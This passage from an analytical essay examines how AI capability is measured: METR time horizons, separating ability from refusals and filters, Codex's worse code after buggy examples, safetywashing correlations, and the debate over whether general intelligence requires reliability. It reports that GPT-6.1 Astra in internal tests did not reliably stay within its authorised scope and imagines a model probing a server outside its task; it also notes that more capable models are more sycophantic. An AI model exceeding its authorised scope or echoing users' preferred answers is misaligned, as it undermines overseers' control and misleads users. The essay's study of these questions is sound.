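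But METR's human data combine people of different abilities, and mixing strong and weak workers would produce the same pattern as mixing easy and hard tasks. Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve fits no better overall than METR's. The evidence that people recover from errors better than models is therefore suggestive at most. A more convincing study would plant the same errors in the work of people and agents and count how many each group found.

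### Where METR's time horizons stand

METR can estimate a horizon well only if its tasks include plenty that the agent fails. By 2026 it was running out of such tasks. In January it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A month later Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR estimated the model's 50 per cent horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. David Rein of METR described such measurements as "extremely noisy".

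In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. If an agent succeeds at nearly every task, researchers can tell that its horizon is long but not how long, and a few more or fewer successes will change the estimate greatly.

On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to the rest of its title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every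 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months. Faisal's account is second-hand, so the figures for Astra are provisional.

The type of task also limits what these horizons show. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all the tasks in METR's original set, that none involves working with or against other agents, and that few punish errors severely. METR acknowledges these differences from ordinary work. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's ordinary day's work, but is closer to what a new hire could do in that time without knowing the background.

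According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If a model never produces a useful design, that looks like a gap in the range of tasks it can do, as with the tasks that GPT-5 always failed. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on its own projects, that the 80 per cent horizon for ordinary research work is far shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that it grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted.

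A week-long horizon also refers to a modest success rate. If Astra's reported figure is a 50 per cent horizon of 40 working hours, its horizons at higher success rates depend on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The table compares the half-life model, a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, and METR's logistic curve with the average slope of about 0.6 from its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

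| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| METR's logistic | 8 hours | 12 minutes |
| Weibull | 6 hours | 2 minutes |

These are illustrations, not measurements of Astra. The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, and they differ most at the high success rates that unsupervised work requires. In Ord's comparison of the fitted curves, the gap at 99 per cent was even wider, a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects the 99 per cent horizon to grow at about the same pace as the others. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a model with a 99 per cent horizon of 2 minutes would need about 15 months to reach 35 minutes.

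## Ability separated from alignment training and filters

A success rate counts what a model does, so a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. If a model withholds an answer it could have given, its failure isn't evidence against the claim that language models already have roughly human breadth. But someone who defends that claim could offer this excuse for every failure, so we need a way to check when it is true.

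### One refused request

Suppose a man gives a model the source code of a program he maintains and asks it to find a security flaw and write a small attack proving the flaw is real. He gets no attack. The model may have been unable to write one. It may have been able to, but declined because of its alignment training. Or it may have written the attack, and a filter blocked it before it reached him.

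When a user asks a model to write an attack and reads "I can't help with that", the message could come from the model or from a filter, and a model that is unable to write the attack may give the same reply. A refusal is therefore no evidence that the model could have done what was asked. A blocked answer isn't evidence either, because a filter that looks for attacks will also block ones that don't work.

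Better evidence comes from changing one thing at a time:

| Test | If the model is unable | If training made it decline | If a filter stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read what the model wrote before the filter acted | An attack that doesn't work | A refusal | A working attack |
| Ask it to find and repair the flaw instead | It misses the flaw or repairs it badly | It repairs the flaw | It repairs the flaw |
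| Give the task to the version from before alignment training | It fails | It often succeeds | It often succeeds |

Only the developer can run the first and last tests. The man can run the middle one, but it is weaker because repairing a flaw takes only part of the skill needed to exploit it. The last test can also mislead, since a model that has only been pre-trained may fail because it continues the request instead of answering it. The causes can also combine. After the developer switches off the filter, the model may still refuse, and it may be unable to do the job even without the refusal.

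Some companies' products allow this comparison, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. If Mythos 5.1 does a task that Fable 5.1 doesn't, and repeated attempts have ruled out chance, the safeguards are the likely explanation. If both fail, either the model lacks the ability or training shared by both versions makes it decline. OpenAI's trusted testers can make a similar comparison when they use the cyber capabilities that the public versions of GPT-6 Astra block. A test of a public version may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

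### Competence and performance

Linguists had a similar problem with people. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about her language, from performance, which is what she does with that knowledge. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" although she knows the past tense of "swim", or misunderstand a sentence with several nested clauses because she runs out of working memory. Both are failures of performance, but if she can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, she lacks competence in that language. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers need the same distinction when they compare people with machines.

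Psychologists tell these cases apart by removing whatever might be getting in the way. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expected things to fall. Removing the obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Researchers therefore had a human family raise a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

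To compare people and machines, Firestone recommends putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. In ARC Prize's puzzle games, Astra did far better once its harness let it keep its train of thought between moves, as the human testers could. This suggests that much of the competence was already there. DeepSeek-V3's trouble with counting letters is a similar case, because it received words in chunks.

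In these terms, claiming that language models lack only reliability roughly amounts to claiming that they have the competence for general intelligence but fall short in performance. But whether an obstacle is superficial depends on which ability is being assessed. A small working memory is superficial when assessing whether someone knows English grammar, but not whether they have general intelligence, because keeping track of a long problem is part of solving it. So a defender of the models can't excuse every lapse of memory or attention as a failure of performance.

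### Trying to do what someone wants

A model trained to decline a request doesn't fit this distinction well, since nothing is hindering it. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", whether or not it succeeds. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as he can to do what his employer wants. The assistant is still aligned if he buys apples because he wrongly believes his employer wants them. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property intent alignment. His example of a system without it was one that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips while people want to flourish.

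On this definition, a system can be aligned or misaligned whether or not it is competent. Its alignment also depends on who H is. A model that refuses to write the attack isn't doing what the user wants, but it may be doing what the company wants. If the company would have been happy for this particular user to have the attack, the model has misjudged the case but isn't misaligned. A filter doesn't affect the model's alignment, because it acts on what the model has already written.

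GPT-6.1 Astra shows why skill and conduct need separate tests. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release and that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is a problem of conduct rather than skill. A model might find every flaw in the program it was given, then start probing a server outside its task, and still get full marks on a test that counts only the flaws. Engineers define reliability as the probability of performing as required, which covers such conduct only if staying within scope is one of the requirements.

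More skill wouldn't necessarily fix this fault, and more persistence could make it worse. Christiano's definition also doesn't specify its cause. The model may have misread its limits, lost track of them during a long task, or understood them throughout and ignored them. One could investigate by asking it to state the limits before it starts and again when it is about to cross them. The original Astra never exceeded its authorised target in OpenAI's launch test, so good conduct in one version didn't guarantee it in the next, though the internal tests of GPT-6.1 may have been harder.

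### Codex and the buggy examples

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), OpenAI's paper on its early programming model Codex, gives two criteria in an appendix for crediting a model with an ability it doesn't normally show. Either is enough. The first is that someone can get the model to do the task with a better prompt, with training on far less data than pre-training used, or with some other technique that draws on what is already in the model. The second is that the model can do another task that requires the ability. A model that repairs the flaw in the man's program meets the second criterion for finding the flaw but not for writing the attack, since repairing a flaw doesn't require writing an attack.

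They then define misalignment in terms of ability. A model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell whether the user wants A or B.

Chen and colleagues gave Codex 158 programming problems. Some prompts began with three correct solutions to other problems, some with three solutions containing subtle bugs, and some with no examples. The bugs were common ones, such as counting one step too far or mistyping a single character. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Since the same model wrote better code after good examples, Chen and colleagues concluded that it could have done so after bad ones. It had learned to continue text in the manner in which it began,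 so it followed bad code with worse code than it was able to write.

They considered another explanation, that Codex did worse because the buggy examples were so unlike its training data. They thought this unlikely, because the public code it trained on is full of such bugs. Their argument is weaker where they assumed, without testing it, that a little training would teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

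The result may also help explain Sinha and colleagues' finding that models make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Part of the cause may be a tendency to match the text so far, though from outside it looks as if the model's ability is running out. If the Codex explanation applies, some unreliability on long tasks comes from this tendency, and developers can correct it without giving the model any new skill.

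### Ability as success when the model tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed whenever it tried. More exactly, model *M* is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, *M* reliably succeeds over a range of X-tasks when its output is best explained as aiming at X. The background conditions include the prompt, how the software picks each token, and the filters.

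One can often test whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the question. "Trying" here doesn't imply an inner life. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model told to say 57 whatever the question will fail the first check, because its correct answer wasn't an attempt at addition. The same check can expose a model that has memorised the answers to a benchmark.

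To find out whether a model has an ability, an examiner sets it many tasks under several sets of conditions and measures how often its attempts succeed. The examiner discards refusals and other outputs that weren't attempts, rather than counting them as failures. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. In the case of the man's program, a model that lacks the ability will write attacks that don't work under any conditions, while a model trained to decline will seldom try but will usually succeed when it does. Harding and Sharadin think that alignment training mostly changes how often a model tries, not its underlying abilities.

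With a perfect filter, the model would keep its general ability to do the task but couldn't do it as the company has deployed the model. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap. A person standing in front of it still has the general ability to break vases, but can't break this one until somebody unwraps it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted their definition and the distinction between competence and performance.

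The definition requires only one set of conditions, so it favours the higher of Astra's two scores on the puzzle games. But Harding and Sharadin also hold that very complex surrounding software amounts to a new model. The Provider Adapter, which preserves and summarises Astra's own work, is probably still a background condition. A harness containing a strategy that people devised for one of the games is much closer to a new system.

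Their definition has trouble with alignment training that works perfectly. If a model would never try to produce hate speech under any conditions, it would seem natural to say that training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. As a possible repair, they suggest requiring that an action that would lead to success be practically available to the model. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This requirement gives the right answer when training works perfectly, but it makes ability depend partly on disposition, since the action becomes less available as training makes the model less likely to try.

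### When a model succeeds only after more training

Suppose a model fails at a task under every prompt and harness anyone tries, and then succeeds after some further training. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so they count the trained model as a new one. Its success is only indirect evidence about the old model, though the evidence is stronger if little training was needed. Chen and colleagues take the same success as enough to show that the old model had the ability, as long as the training drew out something latent and didn't add something new. That condition is reasonable, but it assumes that one can already tell whether training drew out an ability or added it.

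The amount of training doesn't show by itself whether a model already had an ability. A model might get none of 200 questions on tax law right, then get 180 right after a developer trains it on 20 worked answers about income tax. If those 180 include questions on inheritance tax and customs duties, the model must have already known the rules on inheritance, because the 20 answers didn't contain them. It may only have misunderstood what kind of answer was wanted. Another developer might train a model on one sentence giving the real title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. That is even less training, but it gives the model knowledge it didn't have before.

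A better test is therefore whether the model can now do things that weren't in the training. This test can still mislead, because twenty examples might teach a model a general rule it had never known, such as how to convert dates between two calendars, and it could then convert dates it had never seen. Before the training, it would have had the ability to learn the skill quickly but not the skill itself. An examiner assessing what a model can do for a customer today should count only the skill, while one assessing general intelligence may care more about how quickly the model learned it.

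To judge the claim that models lack only reliability, we need to know what the training supplied. If twenty examples bring out knowledge of a whole field, the model's original failure was a poor reason to deny its breadth, but if the training had to teach the field itself, the model lacked breadth.

### How often a model has to succeed

The claim about breadth counts any task at which a model succeeds at least sometimes, which is far too generous if taken literally. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a proof of any theorem. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, its chance of producing a particular 50-token answer is one in 10²⁵⁰. Nobody would say that UNIFORM can prove theorems, so success must be likely enough to count as more than luck.

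*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds for a model's probability of success on a task. Below ε, a number very close to zero, the task is effectively impossible for the model. At δ or above, the model can do the task reliably. Tasks in between are at the edge of what the model is learning. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise distinguishes abilities that are absent, partly present and robustly present, and suggests stating the set of inputs over which a claim holds. It also discusses a definition based on a model's internals, under which a model can add if it contains a circuit that can perform addition, even if that circuit is inactive. By that definition, alignment training that only stops a model from using a circuit leaves the ability intact.

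A single failure is weak evidence too. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail an item by chance, because of ambiguous wording, or because the scoring software misread the answer. A stable pattern of failure across groups of similar tasks is stronger evidence.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) applies this thinking to agents. For each model, it reports a band whose top is the share of tasks the model solves on at least one of four attempts and whose bottom is the share it solves on all four. Suppose a model always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, so the top and bottom are both 90 per cent. If a change in its surroundings leaves it always solving six and never solving the other four, both fall to 60 per cent, and the model has lost ability. If it instead solves each of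 the same nine on at least one attempt but none on all four, it has lost only reliability, and the top stays at 90 per cent while the bottom falls to zero.

For all 13 models that made four attempts, the measured top of the band was lower in the compound, the most complicated version of the agents' surroundings, than in the baseline version. So every model failed all four attempts at some additional tasks. The five stronger models also became less reliable. A loss of reliability alone would be expected to lower the bottom of the band but not the top. Four attempts are too few, however, to be sure that a model has lost the ability to do a task, because a model with a one-in-five chance of success fails all four about 41 per cent of the time. Models may still be able to do some of the tasks that seem lost, but much less reliably.

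### What alignment training does to ability

The best-known early comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of alignment training that adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer. The average score was 73.7 per cent before the training and 74.0 per cent after. OpenAI concluded that the training had not substantially altered the model's ability.

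Individual exams changed much more than the average:

| Exam | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| Art history | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of this is probably chance. The GRE figures, for example, match 23 and 27 right answers out of 40. But an average can also stay the same because real gains in some subjects offset real losses in others. OpenAI left out the written answers because the earlier version was worse at following instructions, which made a fair comparison difficult. The multiple-choice comparison therefore left out instruction following, one of the main things that alignment training improves.

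*Spilling the Beans* (2025), a newer paper, describes training GPT-4.1 to report its hidden objectives truthfully. Its scores did not change significantly after this training on graduate-level science questions, a mathematics competition, or 1,000 questions from the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. The mathematics result is weak evidence because the competition has only 30 problems. The 1,000-question test is better evidence that a developer can change what a model reports about itself without much effect on its knowledge.

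Calibration is less stable, and GPT-4's got worse during the later training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the pre-trained version of Llama 2, Meta's model from 2023, with its chat version. The pre-trained version was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. The paper suggests that the later training may have fitted the model too closely to particular wordings. If so, alignment training can cause some of the sensitivity to wording that lowers reliability scores.

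Worse calibration may or may not mean a loss of ability. Suppose a model used to give 60 per cent confidence to answers that were right 60 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent to those right 80 per cent of the time. If it now gives 90 and 99 per cent, its figures still show which answers are more reliable, and a conversion table would recover the old ones. If it gives 99 per cent for both, its stated confidence no longer distinguishes them, though the information may survive inside the model. *BaseCal* (2026) proposes using signals from the pre-trained model to calibrate confidence, which makes sense if later training has hidden information that the earlier version expressed.

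These results fit the view that alignment training mostly changes how a model uses its abilities, but they don't rule out that it also destroys some.

### Whether truthfulness tests measure general ability

If alignment training and ability were entirely separate, a model's truthfulness score would be a poor predictor of its general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how well scores on many tests that developers use to measure safety predict general ability. They defined safetywashing as presenting a gain in general ability as progress in safety.

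They scored 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They then combined each model's results into one ability score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. Next, they measured how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are the same, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. A higher score on a safety test always means safer behaviour. For calibration, they compared the models' scores with their accuracy on the same questions.

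| Test | What it rewards | Correlation with ability or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Accuracy and calibration together | 95.5% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejecting common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

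For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. The ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. So TruthfulQA was as strongly correlated with general ability as many tests of ability. The correlation also held for pre-trained models, at 69.7 per cent, so differences in alignment training can't fully explain it.

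This seems to contradict the original TruthfulQA study, in which larger models were generally less truthful. The models were newer, but the test format probably matters too. In the multiple-choice version, a model picks from the given answers and can't say "I have no comment", so caution doesn't help it the way knowledge does. The Brier score's high correlation has a similar cause. The score combines calibration with how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, and across models it mostly follows accuracy. This supports the earlier doubt about Princeton's reliability tracker, which uses the Brier score to measure predictability.

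By contrast, more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to repeat the answer the user preferred. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may rise with general ability, while scores on tests of what a model tends to do may not. They warn against relying on that rule without checking it for each test, since plausible arguments about such tests had often turned out wrong.

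A correlation across models is also weak evidence about how two models of similar ability differ. These 26 models ranged from half a billion parameters to hundreds of times that, so differences in ability could easily outweigh everything else. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra score nearly the same on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but Astra hallucinates far less. Similarly, the later MASK study, which Richard Ren also led, found that larger models were no more honest under pressure.

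Truthfulness, in the sense of answering factual questions correctly, therefore largely rises with general ability, but honesty and the willingness to abstain do not. Someone who says models lack truthfulness may want them to have more of the ability they already have, or to behave differently. Only an improvement in ability is good evidence that a model is becoming more generally intelligent.

### Why abstaining is both a skill and a disposition

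One objection to this distinction is that some behaviour depends on both skill and disposition. To say "I don't know" at the right moments, a model needs the skill to recognise when it lacks an answer and the disposition to say so instead of guessing. Similarly, to stay within an authorised scope, it must recognise the boundary and respect it.

This is a problem for any measure that discards non-attempts. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave slightly fewer right answers than the older o4-mini. But if one discards abstentions, as Harding and Sharadin would discard refusals, the newer model looks almost twice as good at answering factual questions. They do warn against trusting results when a model attempts only a narrow range of tasks, but here the choice of when to attempt an answer is part of what one wants to measure.

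Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers. By varying that penalty, an examiner can partly separate a model's ability to recognize which questions it is likely to get wrong from its tendency to guess. A model with this ability should start declining those questions once the penalty makes guessing lower its expected score, whereas a model without it will decline easy and hard questions alike. A model with the ability might still guess out of habit, so passing the test is stronger evidence of the ability than failing is of its absence.

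Ability and alignment training are harder to separate during training. A developer who rewards a model for abstaining only when its answer would be wrong may intend only to make it more cautious. But the model can earn the reward on new questions only by getting better at predicting whether its answers are right. If it does, alignment training has given it a new ability.

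## Whether general intelligence requires reliability

Anyone who says that language models lack only truthfulness, persistence and reliability assumes that general intelligence requires reliability. If it doesn't, today's models may already have general intelligence despite their errors, as four researchers argued in *Nature* in February 2026. If it does, a definition of general intelligence has to specify how much reliability is enough, because people make errors too.

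### Definitions that include reliability

In 2022, after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, Gary Marcus defined AGI as a flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to or better than a human's. He repeated this definition in 2025 and argued that language models don't meet it, because they invent things, don't check their own work and generalise poorly to new circumstances. He suggested calling what they have "broad, shallow intelligence". A model will attempt almost any problem in suitable language, but nobody knows in advance whether the answer will be correct or ludicrous. He blames this on shallow understanding and thinks only deeper understanding will make the models reliable.

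The definition doesn't depend on that diagnosis. If a developer made a model as reliable as a person by having it check every answer in three different ways, the model would satisfy the reliability part of the definition, regardless of what it understood.

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus had already contrasted robust intelligence with "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. One vision system recognised school buses, but not a bus lying on its side on a snowy road. A reading program correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who played in a particular Super Bowl at 38, but answered "Jeff Dean" after someone added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback of that name. Marcus used "robust intelligence" to mean the ability to apply what one knows systematically and reliably, as people expect of an ordinary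 adult. At the time, he considered it a more modest goal than AGI and a step towards it.

François Chollet proposed a different test in 2025, which Marcus quotes with approval. Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer easy to think of problems that ordinary people can solve without training but AI models can't. Legg agreed, provided that the problems are cognitive. But this test is more about the range of problems a model can solve than how reliably it solves them. A model that solved every such problem four times out of five would pass it, but might still fail Marcus's test.

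Some sceptics ask for more than Marcus does. They want a machine to match human reliability on every task, so if people do something correctly 99.999 per cent of the time, the machine must too. That is a natural demand for a task such as reading one's own address, but as a general rule it would exclude most people. If the standard were the median person's reliability in each of 20 unrelated skills, only one person in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, would meet it. Real skills are related, so more people would pass, but most would fall short in at least one.

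Marcus avoids this difficulty by asking only for "comparable" reliability. However, he doesn't say on which tasks, or whether excellence at some can make up for lapses at others. A model that never makes arithmetic errors but often misreads instructions could rank above or below the human level, depending on how much weight each task gets.

### The argument from human error

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument runs roughly like this:

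1. People have general intelligence, so it can't require anything that people lack.
2. Nobody is perfect, even in her own field, and nobody can do every task. General intelligence therefore requires neither perfection nor universal mastery.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by how they behave, converse and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates, and we should judge machines in the same way.
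4. The evidence comes in three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary discovery. Leading models have reached the first two, and few people ever reach the third.
5. Hallucination doesn't cancel this evidence, because people also have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions, and often assert them confidently.

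Johnson, who wrote for the University of California about the argument, cites an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they correctly identified the real humans. She also reports the complaint that business leaders demand perfect reliability from language models, though nobody demands it of individual people.

The second step is sound, but it refutes a position that Marcus doesn't hold. He asks for reliability comparable to a person's, and Chen and colleagues also use people as the standard. Both sides agree that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, but they disagree about whether the models are close enough to people.

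The fourth step is weaker than it looks. Olympiad results show that a model can solve hard problems, but they are little evidence of how often it fails on easy ones. This hardly matters for people, since a student who wins a gold medal in mathematics can almost certainly split a restaurant bill. Chen and colleagues' levels also assume that whatever passes a higher level will pass the lower ones, and this assumption needs to be tested for language models.

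### How often people err

In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus replies to the argument that people hallucinate too. People say false things because they lie, misremember, don't think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. He writes that nobody wants a machine to reproduce these faults, and that the goal of AGI should be a machine that can reason and plan reliably about much of the world.

This is sensible advice for engineers, but it doesn't answer Chen and colleagues, who use human error as a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires reliability. Birds sometimes fly into windows. Aircraft designers have no reason to copy this, but it shows that never hitting a window isn't necessary for flight.

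Marcus also makes a better objection when he argues that the models' errors have different causes from people's. Human error shows only that general intelligence is compatible with the kinds of errors people make, at about the rate people make them. If the models err much more often, or in ways that reveal a missing ability, human error doesn't show that their errors are compatible with general intelligence.

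In some situations people err very often. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". People recalled an obvious related word that wasn't on the list, in this case "sleep", 40 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55 per cent in another. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, some of them misleading. A chatbot that asked the questions and reinforced wrong answers misled people in about 36 per cent of their responses. Accepting false suggestions in this way resembles sycophancy in a language model.

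Comparisons on the same test are more useful, but their results are mixed. On TruthfulQA in 2021, people were truthful far more often than the best model. On the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzle games, Astra scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, even in the harness that discards its reasoning. But the two figures come from different sets of games. The skilled people in METR's study failed many of the longer tasks, though some may have stopped early because the task wasn't worth their time.

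Nobody can combine such figures into one human error rate, because reliability is defined only for a particular set of tasks. But the figures do show that people would fail to meet a requirement of near-perfect reliability on almost any set of difficult tasks.

### The replies to Chen and colleagues

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in a letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard. They write that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and they cite a formal definition of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007.

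That definition gives them less support than they suggest. Legg and Hutter score an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that can simulate the environment, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An agent that succeeds half the time raises its score by becoming more reliable, but the formula contains no minimum. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns nothing, an agent that succeeds half the time everywhere scores the same as one that always succeeds in half the environments, by weight, and always fails in the rest. Reliability counts towards intelligence on this definition, and breadth can make up for a lack of it.

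Their second argument is that good benchmark results don't establish general intelligence. Developers can train models on questions that resemble the tests, and a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled some judges in a Turing test with conversational tricks. They also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The point about benchmarks is fair, though Chen and colleagues treat conversation as only the lowest of three levels. The economic evidence is weak, because firms may be slow to use a machine for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

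Their third argument is that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons could sort photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude from this that the pigeons could reason about people in other ways.

The best evidence in the reply is *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, by Edoardo Loru, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2025), in which six language models and a group of non-experts rated the reliability of news sites. Both followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, looking up material from the site and justifying a rating. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but they used different criteria. According to the reply, the difference was greatest for controversial sources with mixed or incomplete evidence.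 People often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, and mentioned uncertainty, missing corroboration or the consequences of an error. The models tended to give a confident rating, even when the material included explicit statements that the evidence was uncertain.

A test that counted only the verdicts would have missed this. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors take it to show that the models substitute plausible wording for an assessment of the evidence. Another explanation is that the models could recognise the uncertainty but had learned to answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues showed that most benchmarks reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Announcing a penalty for wrong ratings, as they propose for benchmarks, would help distinguish the two explanations. The study also predates Astra, which invents answers less often than its predecessor.

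Other critics object to the third step, which judges intelligence by behaviour. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and models as two comparable black boxes. According to Vannacci, engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting tokens, which is enough to explain their behaviour without involving intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that Chen and colleagues assume functionalism, the theory that a mind is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour. Neither objection concerns reliability, since both would apply equally to a model that never made an error. Vannacci's also sets a demanding standard for intelligence, since a complete account of how neurons fire might one day explain everything a person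 does, and it wouldn't follow that people lack intelligence.

### Failures that newer models no longer show

Much of the evidence for unreliability is out of date. In 2020 Marcus gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a sentence about six frogs on a log, in which two leave and three join. GPT-2 gave the new number of frogs as seventeen. It also placed clothes left at the dry cleaner's "at my mom's house". These were fair examples of what language models did then, but leading models now handle such questions easily, so the examples are no longer evidence about the models people use.

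Other failures have shrunk in newer models. Nature Asia (2025) summarises a study by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues that tested whether models can acknowledge that someone holds a false belief. When the belief was another person's, as in "Mary believes that...", accuracy fell by 15.5 per cent for older models and by only 1.6 per cent for newer ones. The models had more trouble with the user's own false beliefs, because they corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

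Marcus's claim in *Humans versus Machines* that language models never check what they say is also no longer strictly true. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a program to test its predictions about a game against what happened. Marcus could reply that the harness made the checking possible, but the model decided to check and wrote the test.

The disappearance of a famous failure can mislead in the opposite way. Marcus noted in 2025 that no system could solve every variation of the river-crossing puzzle, but the variations that caused trouble kept changing, perhaps because developers had responded to published examples. A developer who trains a model on one faulty answer may fix that answer and little else. New problems are better evidence, and the best scores on ARC Prize's private games rose steeply between March and September 2026.

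Striking examples are a poor guide to how often a model fails, because people share the silliest wrong answers. A model that answers 99.9 per cent of simple questions correctly will still get 10,000 wrong out of ten million.

### The rate of errors and their pattern

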